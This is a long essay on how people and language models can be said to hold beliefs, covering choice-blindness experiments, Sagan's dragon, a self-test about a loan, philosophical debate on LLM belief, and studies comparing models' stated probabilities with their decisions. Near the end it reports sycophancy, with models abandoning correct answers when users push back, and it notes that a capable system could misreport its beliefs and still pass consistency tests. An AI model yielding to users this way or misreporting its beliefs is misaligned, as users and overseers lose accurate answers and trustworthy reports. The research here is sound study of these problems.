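The more serious mistakes are about what people think, not only why they think it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students who agreed about busing met in groups of three to discuss it with a fourth student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against them. Most of those in favour of busing came to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers, warning them that the researchers would check. Students who hadn't been in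 a discussion remembered accurately. But those who had been argued out of supporting busing recalled, on average, that they had opposed it from the start, and no one in the discussion groups said that the discussion had changed their mind.

In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed that people may defend the opposite of an opinion they have just given. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate how far they agreed with 12 statements about moral principles or current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. When people turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions beside the ratings they had given. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that now meant the opposite. Of the participants, 69 per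 cent accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. Hall and Johansson call this *choice blindness*.

They repeated the trick during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, with questions that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. This time they altered enough answers to put each person in the opposing camp. People noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and 92 per cent endorsed the altered overall score. When asked again how they meant to vote, up to 48 per cent were willing to consider switching coalitions, whereas ordinary polls counted about 10 per cent as swing voters.

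Some people may have been too polite to object or assumed they had misread the question the first time. People also have good reason to trust a form they filled in themselves, since they do forget what they ticked. And a tick on a questionnaire may record a passing opinion, so these studies don't show that people lose track of beliefs they live by. A woman who resigned from a job over email surveillance would surely notice if her form recorded her as approving of it.

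But politeness can't explain everything, because in a later experiment with 140 people, altered answers shifted participants' political attitudes for at least a week. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for the altered answers. They had false evidence about their own opinion, considered the issue with that in mind, and found reasons for the other side. So they could have used both routes to self-knowledge and still ended up with an opinion they hadn't held before the experiment.

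### The dragon in the garage

A person may also have a reason to misjudge what she believes. Dennett uses *belief in belief* for the conviction that believing something is good or important. Someone can think that faith in God makes people kinder, encourage it in her children and defend it in public, whether or not she believes in God herself. Belief in belief differs from what Mellor calls believing that one believes, but easily leads to it. Someone who thinks that a decent person would believe something, and that she is decent, will tend to assume that she believes it.

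In an example written for another purpose in 1995, Carl Sagan described a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. A visitor sees only paint tins and an old tricycle, and the man says the dragon is invisible. She offers to spread flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but he says the dragon floats. He also explains away every other test she suggests. Sagan asked how such a dragon differs from no dragon at all.

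In a 2007 essay, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the story to ask what the man believes. The man knows which results he will have to explain away before anyone has opened a bag of flour, so some part of his mind must expect exactly what he would see in an empty garage. Yudkowsky concludes that the man believes he ought to believe in the dragon, and perhaps believes that he does, but expects what someone who thinks there is no dragon would expect.

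This is a good test, but a person can predict a negative result for honest reasons. A physicist would also predict that flour won't reveal neutrinos, which pass through almost everything. She can say what would reveal them, though, and she worked out their properties before a visitor proposed the flour. A man whose dragon had failed twenty earlier tests might have learned to expect another failure. So we should ask whether he expects anything that a person without a dragon would not, and whether he said so before the test.

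### A self-test on one claim

Nora would like to be the kind of sister who trusts her brother, so she has something in common with the man with the dragon. Suppose it is the middle of March and she wants to know whether she believes that he will repay her. She has already considered whether he will, and concluded that he will. She can now look for five further signs of belief, each of which could also have another cause.

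Nora can begin by imagining that she opens her bank statement on 1 April and noticing whether she expects to see the $3,000. If she has already thought of what she will tell her husband when it isn't there, that counts against her believing that it will be. But people also picture what they fear, and a passenger may imagine a crash throughout a flight that she is confident will land safely. So Nora should check whether imagining the money missing has affected what she does, for instance whether she has put off a purchase that she would need the money for.

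Nora's surprise on the day is harder to fake, since it comes before she has time to decide how to feel. If the money arrives and she is astonished, she probably wasn't expecting it, though she may be surprised only that it came early, or mistake relief for surprise. She may also misremember what she expected. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. By the middle of April Nora may be sure that she knew all along, so she should write down in March what she expects.

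Nora can't decently bet against her brother, but she can imagine a cousin offering her $1,500 now in return for whatever he repays. If she expects him to repay everything or nothing, and cares only about how much money she ends up with, she should accept only if she thinks he is less than 50 per cent likely to pay. But she might accept because she needs cash this week, or refuse because selling a brother's debt feels shabby. An imaginary offer is also weaker evidence than a real one, because she has to predict what she would do and may predict whatever a trusting sister would do.

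Her plans are better evidence because she made them before she was testing herself. She left the money out of her budget in January, but that might only be prudence, like that of the woman who planned her house around the highest estimate. To find out, she can look at plans in which being too hopeful would do no harm. If she has a list of things to do with any spare money this year, and the $3,000 isn't on it either, caution is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

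The last sign is whether she draws inferences from the repayment unprompted. The Gifford Lectures mention Ramsey's idea that each new belief gives a person one more premise to reason from, and Price stresses that people rely on these premises whenever they reason, not only when they are deciding what to do. If Nora believes her brother will pay, she might think in passing that he must be managing his money better, or that their mother can stop worrying. If none of this has ever occurred to her, the proposition may have very little effect on her thinking, or she may just have been busy and had no occasion to think of it. But once she starts looking for such thoughts, she will produce them, so she would do better to reread her messages from February and see what she took for granted when writing about something else.

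All five signs can mislead her in the same direction if she is in a low mood. If she feels hopeless, she may expect no repayment from her brother and no promotion at work, and conclude that she never trusted him. She can test for this by asking herself about unrelated matters and by repeating the exercise on a better day. If her doubts about the loan come and go with her doubts about everything else, they are weak evidence of what she believes about the loan.

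*Selective memory* is harder to notice, because the search feels thorough. Chaiken and Baldwin's students had all sometimes acted in environmentally friendly ways and sometimes been wasteful, and how they saw themselves depended on which occasions the questions brought to mind. If Nora asks herself when she has doubted her brother, she will remember the evening she changed the subject, but if she asks when she has trusted him, she will remember lending him the money. She needs to ask both questions and give more weight to things that happened before she had an answer in mind.

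The *wish to be a believer* is the hardest to allow for, since it can affect what she does as well as what she notices. If she has learned that believers make plans, she might book a holiday with the $3,000 to prove to herself that she trusts him. Her husband is better placed to judge, so he can write down what he thinks she expects, without showing her, and they can compare notes before 31 March. He may be wrong too, especially if he never liked the loan. But if he writes that she will be amazed to see the money, and she notices that she booked the one holiday on the list with free cancellation, she has some reason to think he is right.

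## Whether language models can have beliefs at all

Nora's husband can compare what she says about the loan with her budget and her holiday booking. Suppose Nora is planning a garden where small children will play, and she asks a chat assistant which plants to avoid. It replies that foxgloves are poisonous. The reply is correct, but the assistant has no garden or children of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether its words express any belief.

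The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that continues text. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the first, they give it the beginnings of passages from a huge collection of writing, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word. They adjust its internal numbers, called *weights*, to make the word the writer used more probable. In the second stage, people or other AI systems rate the network's replies, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely.

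An LLM's assertions are weak evidence of belief. People write that foxgloves are poisonous, and raters approve of replies that agree, so training would push a model to say this whether or not anything in the model amounts to taking it to be true. When Nora says the same thing, the best explanation is usually that she believes it.

But a model could still have beliefs even if its words can be explained another way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls arguments against LLM minds "etiological" when they appeal to the causes of what models do, and finds that they are not decisive. A model might predict words well partly because it represents what they are about. For example, some grasp of physics would help it continue a physics textbook.

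### From caution to the whole hog

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that as LLMs got better at imitating human language, people would increasingly see them as human-like, especially if people used words such as "believes" to describe them. In the 2024 version, he pointed out that we ordinarily use the word for agents that can check their beliefs against the world, which a bare LLM can't do. He thought the word would fit better as developers gave models images, tools and robotic bodies. Many assistants now have images and tools, so his caution about bare models no longer applies to them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that by 2025 Shanahan was drawing on the idea that a model simulates many characters, and that he suggested its "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

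Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think LLMs have minds much like ours. They start with something users can observe: ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, they say, which requires intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. They think it is enough that people can reasonably rely on these links unless there is strong evidence against doing so, even if the links don't hold by definition. They don't think LLMs' mistakes count for much against this view, since children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

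Inferring belief from knowledge is less safe than this suggests, since most people credited Kate with knowing the date in her history exam but not with believing it. Cappelen and Dever could treat Kate as an exception, since an LLM answers a far wider range of questions. But LLMs are trained with rewards for good answers, which is a reason to wonder whether they are exceptions too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the starting point in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an LLM's words could have literal meaning only if it had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, the assistant hasn't told Nora anything about foxgloves. Cappelen and Dever would argue instead that the assistant plainly has told her something, so it has whatever intentions that requires.

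Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), start instead from theories of belief, nearly all of which require some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find quite strong evidence that LLMs represent the world, but are undecided about whether LLMs have the dispositions. The most serious doubt is whether the dispositions are stable, because slightly rewording a question can produce a very different reply. If the assistant warned Nora about "foxgloves" but recommended "Digitalis", the plant's botanical name, it would be hard to say that it had a belief about the plant.

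### Belief* and quasi-belief

Schwitzgebel's dispositional account allows a robot to believe things, but a system with no conscious experiences, such as surprise, would be an in-between case at best. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, expects people to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time. In the meantime he proposes the term belief*, with an asterisk, for belief without any conscious aspect. A language model might have a belief* that foxgloves are poisonous if:

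- it consistently outputs this when someone asks directly;
- it often outputs it when the fact is relevant to something else, such as a planting plan for a nursery school;
- it rarely outputs a denial, a claim not to know, or a denial of something that plainly follows;
- when the fact and its other beliefs* together imply something important to the text it is producing, it commonly outputs that conclusion or enters a state that makes a later output of it easier;
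- all this is fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that models didn't generally meet these conditions, though they probably did well enough on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to have beliefs* about it. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. That model is now old, so the example is more useful for illustrating the test than as evidence about current systems.

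Belief* is weaker than strict belief because strict belief also shapes feeling. A system could meet all five conditions for believing* that foxgloves are poisonous and still feel no alarm at a child with one in her mouth.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets aside the question of real belief. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour, in an appropriate way, as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Nora can say that the assistant quasi-believes that foxgloves are poisonous, and predict that it will leave them out of a plan, without claiming that it believes anything.

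In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have. Chalmers admits that they are easy to have, and that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the flat it cleans. Congdon adds that telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once. He thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is a prediction about what fits the context, not a psychological state.

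The Roomba example shows only that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, which was never in dispute. It would be a problem if people took quasi-belief as proof that a model has beliefs, or as proof that it has nothing more. The villain example is a more serious objection, because a belief shouldn't reverse when a model is asked to play a part. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, and that a model lacks quasi-beliefs on subjects where its behaviour is too erratic. A model playing a villain may not be reversing its beliefs anyway, any more than an actor is. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact.

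### When the only conduct is more text

If Nora says that foxgloves are poisonous, her husband can see whether she plants them. The closest check on a text-only model that says the same is to ask it for a planting plan. A plan without foxgloves would fit its earlier reply. But the plan is also text, and the model learned to produce both from writers who call foxgloves poisonous and advise keeping them away from children.

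People's conduct is a good check on their words partly because acting demands more of them than speaking. The head of department can easily praise her staff, but she finds it hard to take a week's leave. A text-only model gives up no more by making a plan than by making an assertion, and it has no use for the $2 that researchers offered American partisans. Agreement between its words and plans is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for Nora, but a conflict is still informative. If the model called foxgloves poisonous and then put them next to the sandpit in its plan, it would fail Schwitzgebel's second condition.

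Goldstein and Levinstein think that a system can act in many ways through text alone. They argue that a human whose whole life took place in writing could still have beliefs and desires. They cite a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change in this way, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer.

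This is suggestive, but while we can assume that a human player wants the money, we are as unsure what a model wants, if anything, as we are what it believes. People have also written a great deal about fair offers, and a model could be imitating that writing.

When a model can use tools, comparing what it says with what it does is more like making that comparison for a person. Developers call a model an *agent* if it can carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and code editors. If Nora's assistant can order from a nursery, the order is still a string of text, but another program acts on it and the plants arrive. A coding agent breaks a goal into steps, edits files, runs tests and tries again if they fail. An observer can compare what the agent reports about a file with what the file contains and what the agent does next.

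Schwitzgebel's imagined nursing robot makes this even clearer. The robot leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the next day, it returns to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. The obvious explanation for both the trip and the question is that the robot believed*, wrongly, that the pills were still in the drawer.

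Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about agents. Users set their goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have given them shallow habits that depend on the prompt instead of a settled order of priorities. Having goals set by users is only a weak objection to belief, since a builder works to her client's goals and still has beliefs about whether the wall is straight. Knowing the goal also makes an agent's beliefs easier to identify, because it leaves fewer explanations of what the agent does. Keeping notes between sessions would partly make up for the missing memories. Finding out whether the habits are shallow requires changing the prompts and seeing which habits persist.

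### One believer or several

Suppose the assistant tells Nora that foxgloves are poisonous and, in a separate conversation, tells her mother that they are harmless. Either the assistant is a single believer that has contradicted itself, or each conversation has its own believer and the two disagree.

Chalmers prefers to identify the believer, or quasi-believer, with the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. He prefers the thread to a single instance because a company can change models partway through a conversation. He doesn't think the believer is the model itself, meaning the abstract function that the weights define, because the model doesn't change during a conversation and its behaviour varies too much between contexts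 to fit one coherent set of beliefs. Nor does he think it is the hardware, since computers in New York, Texas and California might produce successive replies to one user while also handling many other people's conversations.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that changing the model changes the mind. They describe a test in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before Claude began the line. As a model writes, it uses stored results of its earlier processing as well as the visible words. A different model that took over after "His hunger" would receive the words but not those results, and might end the line with "habit".

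They also propose two views based on *personas*, the stable characters a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of one virtual instance in which a single persona is active. On the *model-persona* view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona in a given model, across all its conversations. Similarly, *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues from an interpretationist standpoint that the character has a mind but the underlying LLM does not.

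The views imply different numbers of believers, as the table shows. It assumes that the persona is the usual assistant except where it changes.

| Who believes | Two conversations, same model | One conversation, model changes | One conversation, persona changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Virtual instance | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Thread | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Instance-persona | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model-persona | 1 | 2 | 2 |

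Beckmann and Butlin have preliminary evidence that personas leave traces inside a model. They used a conversation that had gradually led a model to claim to be conscious. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. After they edited the stored traces of this persona, without changing the words of the conversation, it called itself a "language model" every time.

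But a new persona still has access to everything the model processed under the old one. So the change seems more like what happened to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. People usually say he was the same person afterwards. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between the virtual instance view and the two persona views.

The choice of believer affects what counts as evidence. If the model is the believer, its replies to Nora and her mother are inconsistent, which counts against its having a belief about foxgloves. If each conversation has its own believer, the replies show only that two believers disagree. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest this second view as one way to deal with unstable replies. Taken too far, it could explain away any inconsistency by attributing the awkward reply to a different believer.

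A sensible limit depends on where the information comes from. What the assistant says about foxgloves comes from the same weights in both conversations, so we should expect it to give both women the same answer. The fact that Nora's garden faces north appears only in her conversation, so we should test for a belief about it only there.

### True, or only convincing

The library manager's belief was incorrect if the library opened late. It is less clear whether a model that outputs a falsehood about foxgloves has got something wrong or has only failed to satisfy somebody. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, holds that we shouldn't count LLM output as assertion because its norm is plausibility, not truth. Her evidence is that models produce plausible falsehoods and then invent support for them.

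Cappelen and Dever answer that people also talk a lot of nonsense and still aim at truth. They think training can give a model aims much as natural selection gave hearts their function, because training keeps weights that score well and changes those that score badly.

This may well give a model an aim, but training rewards matching human writing and pleasing raters. Human writing includes novels, rumours and advertisements, so truth is an aim only as far as it improves the training score. It often does if representing the world is a good way to predict text. A salesman who talks to please customers can still have false beliefs about his stock. Similarly, a truth norm might apply to what a model represents even if it is trained to produce output that pleases people.

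Asking the assistant whether it would be mistaken if foxgloves were harmless won't settle this, since it would probably say yes just because people do. Helton's requirement that believers be able to revise their beliefs gives a better test. Models seem to fail it because their weights normally stay fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation. A model that has seen the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi will often do better when asked for Marie Curie's. In one study, GPT-2 learned from such examples much as an ideal reasoner would, improving as it saw more of them. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that Helton's argument could allow LLMs to have beliefs that are active during a conversation, even if nothing stored in the weights is a belief.

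However, a model can change its reply without responding to evidence. Cappelen and Dever mention that if ChatGPT names John McDowell as the author of *The Varieties of Reference* and a user says that it was Gareth Evans, it thanks the user and corrects itself. The user is right, but a model that had learned to please users might respond the same way to a false correction.

A tester could apply Flores's contrast between evidence and bullying to the assistant by trying to convince it, in two separate conversations, that foxgloves are harmless. In one, she would insist without giving reasons. In the other, she would supply a detailed and apparently reliable toxicology report. If insistence worked as well as the report, the assistant would seem to be satisfying the user. If only the report worked, there would be a better case that the assistant responds to evidence. Even then, its reply might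 change without its belief changing. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model could have the stable goal of pleasing the user and output things it doesn't believe.

### What experiments could settle

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute disputes about LLMs' abilities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Some positions on belief therefore leave little for experiments to settle. Cappelen and Dever think everyday observation already gives the answer, which doesn't depend on how models work inside. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument depends on what meaning requires. Schwitzgebel's question about full belief depends on consciousness, and he doesn't expect a test for consciousness that all sides would accept. Researchers can check whether a system has the senses and tools that Shanahan thought relevant, but they can't check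 whether belief requires them.

Researchers can test for belief* and quasi-belief by asking a model about foxgloves in many ways and counting how often its outputs are consistent. Interpretationists can use the same results as evidence of belief itself. Representationalists also need to know what happens inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists have the easier task, since researchers can inspect every number in a model but not every cell in a living brain. Representationalists would still need to observe what the model does, because a representation of foxgloves as poisonous is a belief only if it has the right effects, such as making the model leave foxgloves off Nora's order when she hasn't mentioned poison.

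## Testing whether a model's answers and choices express one belief

Nora's assistant might call foxgloves poisonous when she asks about them, leave them off an order, and still rate the risk to a toddler as low. Each output could come from a separate pattern in how the assistant puts words together. If one belief produced all of them, someone who had seen a few should be able to predict the rest.

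Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this idea on nine models. They tried to sum up a model's answers about one uncertain matter in a single number, then checked how well that number predicted answers they had held back.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

The experiment used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a short profile of a patient from a US health survey and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge whether one particular player was. In the third, it had to judge which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

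Smolin and Wilder asked the model 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The model answered one with a number between 0 and 1, one with a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges of probability. The other 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

One of these decisions came with no rule. The other 12 expressed four rules, each in three ways. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least a third. Another told it that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point if not. Someone who cared only about the expected result should give the same answer to all three, because the formula for betting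 thresholds, 1/(r + 1), gives one third when r is 2.

### One number behind the answers

The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief that, for instance, the patient has the disease. Smolin and Wilder connected it to each yes-or-no decision with the equation

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × logit(z).

Here a is the decision (1 means yes), and Pr(a = 1 | z) is the probability that the model says yes when its degree of belief is z. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 0.5, negative below 0.5 and positive above. The number β measures how sharply the decision responds to z, and α shifts the point at which yes becomes more likely than no. Each question has its own α and β. For the question that asks for a number, they assumed that the model's answers scatter around z, which puts z on the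 same scale as ordinary probabilities.

They also required β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes yes more likely. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any set of answers. For example, sixteen yes-or-no answers could be written as sixteen digits after a decimal point, and an observer who knew the code could read off every answer from a number that had nothing to do with kidneys.

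The restriction also follows from how beliefs should guide choices. If someone would rather screen sick people than healthy ones, becoming more confident that a patient is sick should never make them less inclined to screen. A model that screened when it was 10 per cent confident, refused at 30 and screened again at 60 would not be acting on its confidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this condition holds for a very broad class of decision-makers, including those who choose partly at random, whatever their preferences.

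When a prompt sets a threshold τ for saying yes, the equation can take the threshold into account:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ)).

As an invented example, suppose α is 0, β is 4 and the model's z for a patient is 0.25. The odds of disease are then 1 to 3, so logit(z) is about −1.099. If the prompt sets the screening threshold at one third, logit(τ) is about −0.693. The difference is −0.405, and multiplying it by 4 gives −1.62, so the probability that the model will recommend screening is about 0.17. If the prompt lowers the threshold to one fifth, logit(τ) is about −1.386, the difference becomes +0.288, and the probability rises to about 0.76.

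The model has the same degree of belief in both cases, but it usually refuses under one rule and agrees under the other. With a β of 1, the two probabilities would be 0.40 and 0.57, so the decisions would depend much less on the patient and the rule. With a very large β, the model would almost always say yes above the threshold and no below it.

### How well one number predicts the rest

Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other fixed quantities from most of the cases and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they inferred z from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

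They scored the predictions by how often two cases were put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower, roughly in line with the models' general ability. Even the weaker models tended to say yes more often as z rose, but the relation was noisy, whereas the strong models came close to switching from no to yes at a threshold.

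In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the equation from two of the three wordings of the rules and predicted answers to the third. They also estimated it in two domains and predicted decisions in the third. The most capable models remained highly predictable, but predictions for the others became much less accurate. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing a more flexible curve, brought no detectable improvement.

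In practice, an observer may not need 16 questions. For the best models, the answer to the single request for a probability had more than 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For weak models, it was a much worse predictor.

Weaker models also responded differently to rules that should have been equivalent. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to say yes under a stated threshold. In the equation, this would appear as a different α for bets. If that α is −2 and β is 4, a model offered odds that imply a threshold of 0.20 has a better than even chance of accepting only when z is above about 0.29. These framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail.

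Framing effects therefore don't show that a model has no belief. A model might put the chance of an event at 60 per cent but refuse a 2 to 1 bet on it because it expresses the same degree of belief inconsistently in words and choices. People do this too, for instance when they turn down a favourable bet because they hate losing.

The model's answers might also agree because every question included the full profile, which would explain the good predictions. Similarly, two doctors who had never met would agree about which patients were at risk if both had read the same notes. An observer could predict one doctor's screening decisions from the other's estimates, although no single state of mind produced both.

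In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They continued each line five times, each time asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning came before. Decisions and stated probabilities also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. Because the evidence was identical, the improvement came from something the reasoning had added, which then affected several different answers. Two conversations with one model can therefore end in different degrees of belief about the same patient, which matters to the dispute over which entity holds the belief.

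These results support quasi-belief better than strict belief. A simple program that calculated the risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would pass the main test perfectly. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Each of their questions also concerns a single decision and directs the model to the uncertain matter, so they can't show whether its conclusion would come up unprompted when it reasons about something else.

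### Bets and diagnoses that don't match

Earlier experiments had found much less agreement between what models state and what they choose. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence that an event would happen, then gave the model the market's probability and told it to bet. A model that is 30 per cent confident should bet against the event if the market's probability is 45 per cent.

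Each model bet in line with its own confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and in many cases GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against theirs more than half the time. Most of the models could bet sensibly on a coin toss, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain this.

The market price might have changed the models' estimates, since it is evidence of what other forecasters think. But a model that raised its estimate from 30 to 40 per cent would still have bet against the event, only with a smaller stake. Models also mostly chose the same side whether Pal and colleagues told them to maximise their expected winnings or to bet more cautiously, so the bets weren't random. The models may therefore have bet according to a different estimate from the one they had stated, formed while they were reasoning about the bet.

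Other choices have matched stated confidence better. In the 2025 study *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, models decided whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail. The study found that their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

Yamin and colleagues looked for a subtler mismatch in four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects everything relevant that the model took from the evidence, also knowing its decision should not help predict whether the patient has the condition.

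Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. The disease should be equally common among those 40 and the other 60. If 20 of the 40 have it but only 10 of the 60 do, the model's choices contain information that its stated probability does not include.

Every combination of model and task failed this test, though the failures were often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, and about 15 per cent for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. Decisions usually moved in the right direction as stated probabilities rose. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly showed this pattern, and only one clearly violated it.

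The models' stated probabilities were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. If 30 per cent of patients like this one smoke, and the chance of disease is 20 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for the rest, the chance for a patient whose smoking status is unknown should be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 13 per cent. Models typically missed such totals by much more than a statistical model trained on the real data did. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well were not necessarily better at this. A doctor can also act on probabilities that don't add up, so inconsistent probabilities alone are weak evidence that a system has no beliefs.

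Yamin and colleagues also caution that a pass shows only that the model's behaviour on these cases is compatible with its really holding the belief it reports. A sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

A believer should also change her confidence by the right amount when she gets new evidence. By *Bayes' rule*, her new odds should equal her old odds times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of diabetes, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then sees a glucose reading that it considers three times as likely in a diabetic as in someone without diabetes. The new odds should be 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If the model now says 80 per cent, its answers contradict each other, even if the patient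 turns out to be diabetic.

Pal and colleagues ran this check on real patient records, showing the models some measurements first and the rest later. The gap between what a model stated and what its earlier answers implied was typically about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, and 50 for the least consistent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger models were not necessarily more consistent. For every model except GPT-4o, the probabilities stated after seeing the whole record predicted the diagnosis worse than those stated after seeing part of it.

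Departing from Bayes' rule can be harmless or even useful. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having models take in evidence. With some, the models updated their probabilities almost as Bayes' rule requires, while with others they seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation from the model's own probabilities. The researchers conclude that those probabilities describe the world inaccurately. If a model badly misjudges how common high glucose is among diabetics, applying Bayes' rule correctly will still give a bad answer, and a cruder method may avoid the error.

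Newer models follow Bayes' rule better if they can reason first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented classes of proteins, so the models couldn't recall the answers from training. Without reasoning, models broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated the answers to problems that had no exact solution.

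Differences in the models and prompts help to explain the conflicting results. Pal and colleagues used older models and, in the diabetes study, allowed only a one-letter answer, whereas every prompt that Smolin and Wilder used for a decision or a probability told the model to reason first. The newer results are a better guide to current systems. But getting the right probability in an exercise about probabilities shows what Ryle would call a capacity, and belief also requires a tendency to use it. A model might update its probabilities perfectly on protein measurements but not in the middle of a long negotiation. Similarly, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models could update in an approximately Bayesian way but did so less well as an interaction went on.

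### Giving way to the user

So far the evidence has been facts about a patient or an event, but users also offer opinions, and models often adopt them. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear *sycophancy*.

Pal and colleagues measured how easily models give up an answer. They asked models questions about code, general facts, graduate science and school mathematics, then challenged both right and wrong answers, for example by saying that the answer was incorrect.

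| Model | Kept a correct answer | Kept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 52% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all its correct answers about code, but only 24 per cent of its correct answers to short factual questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

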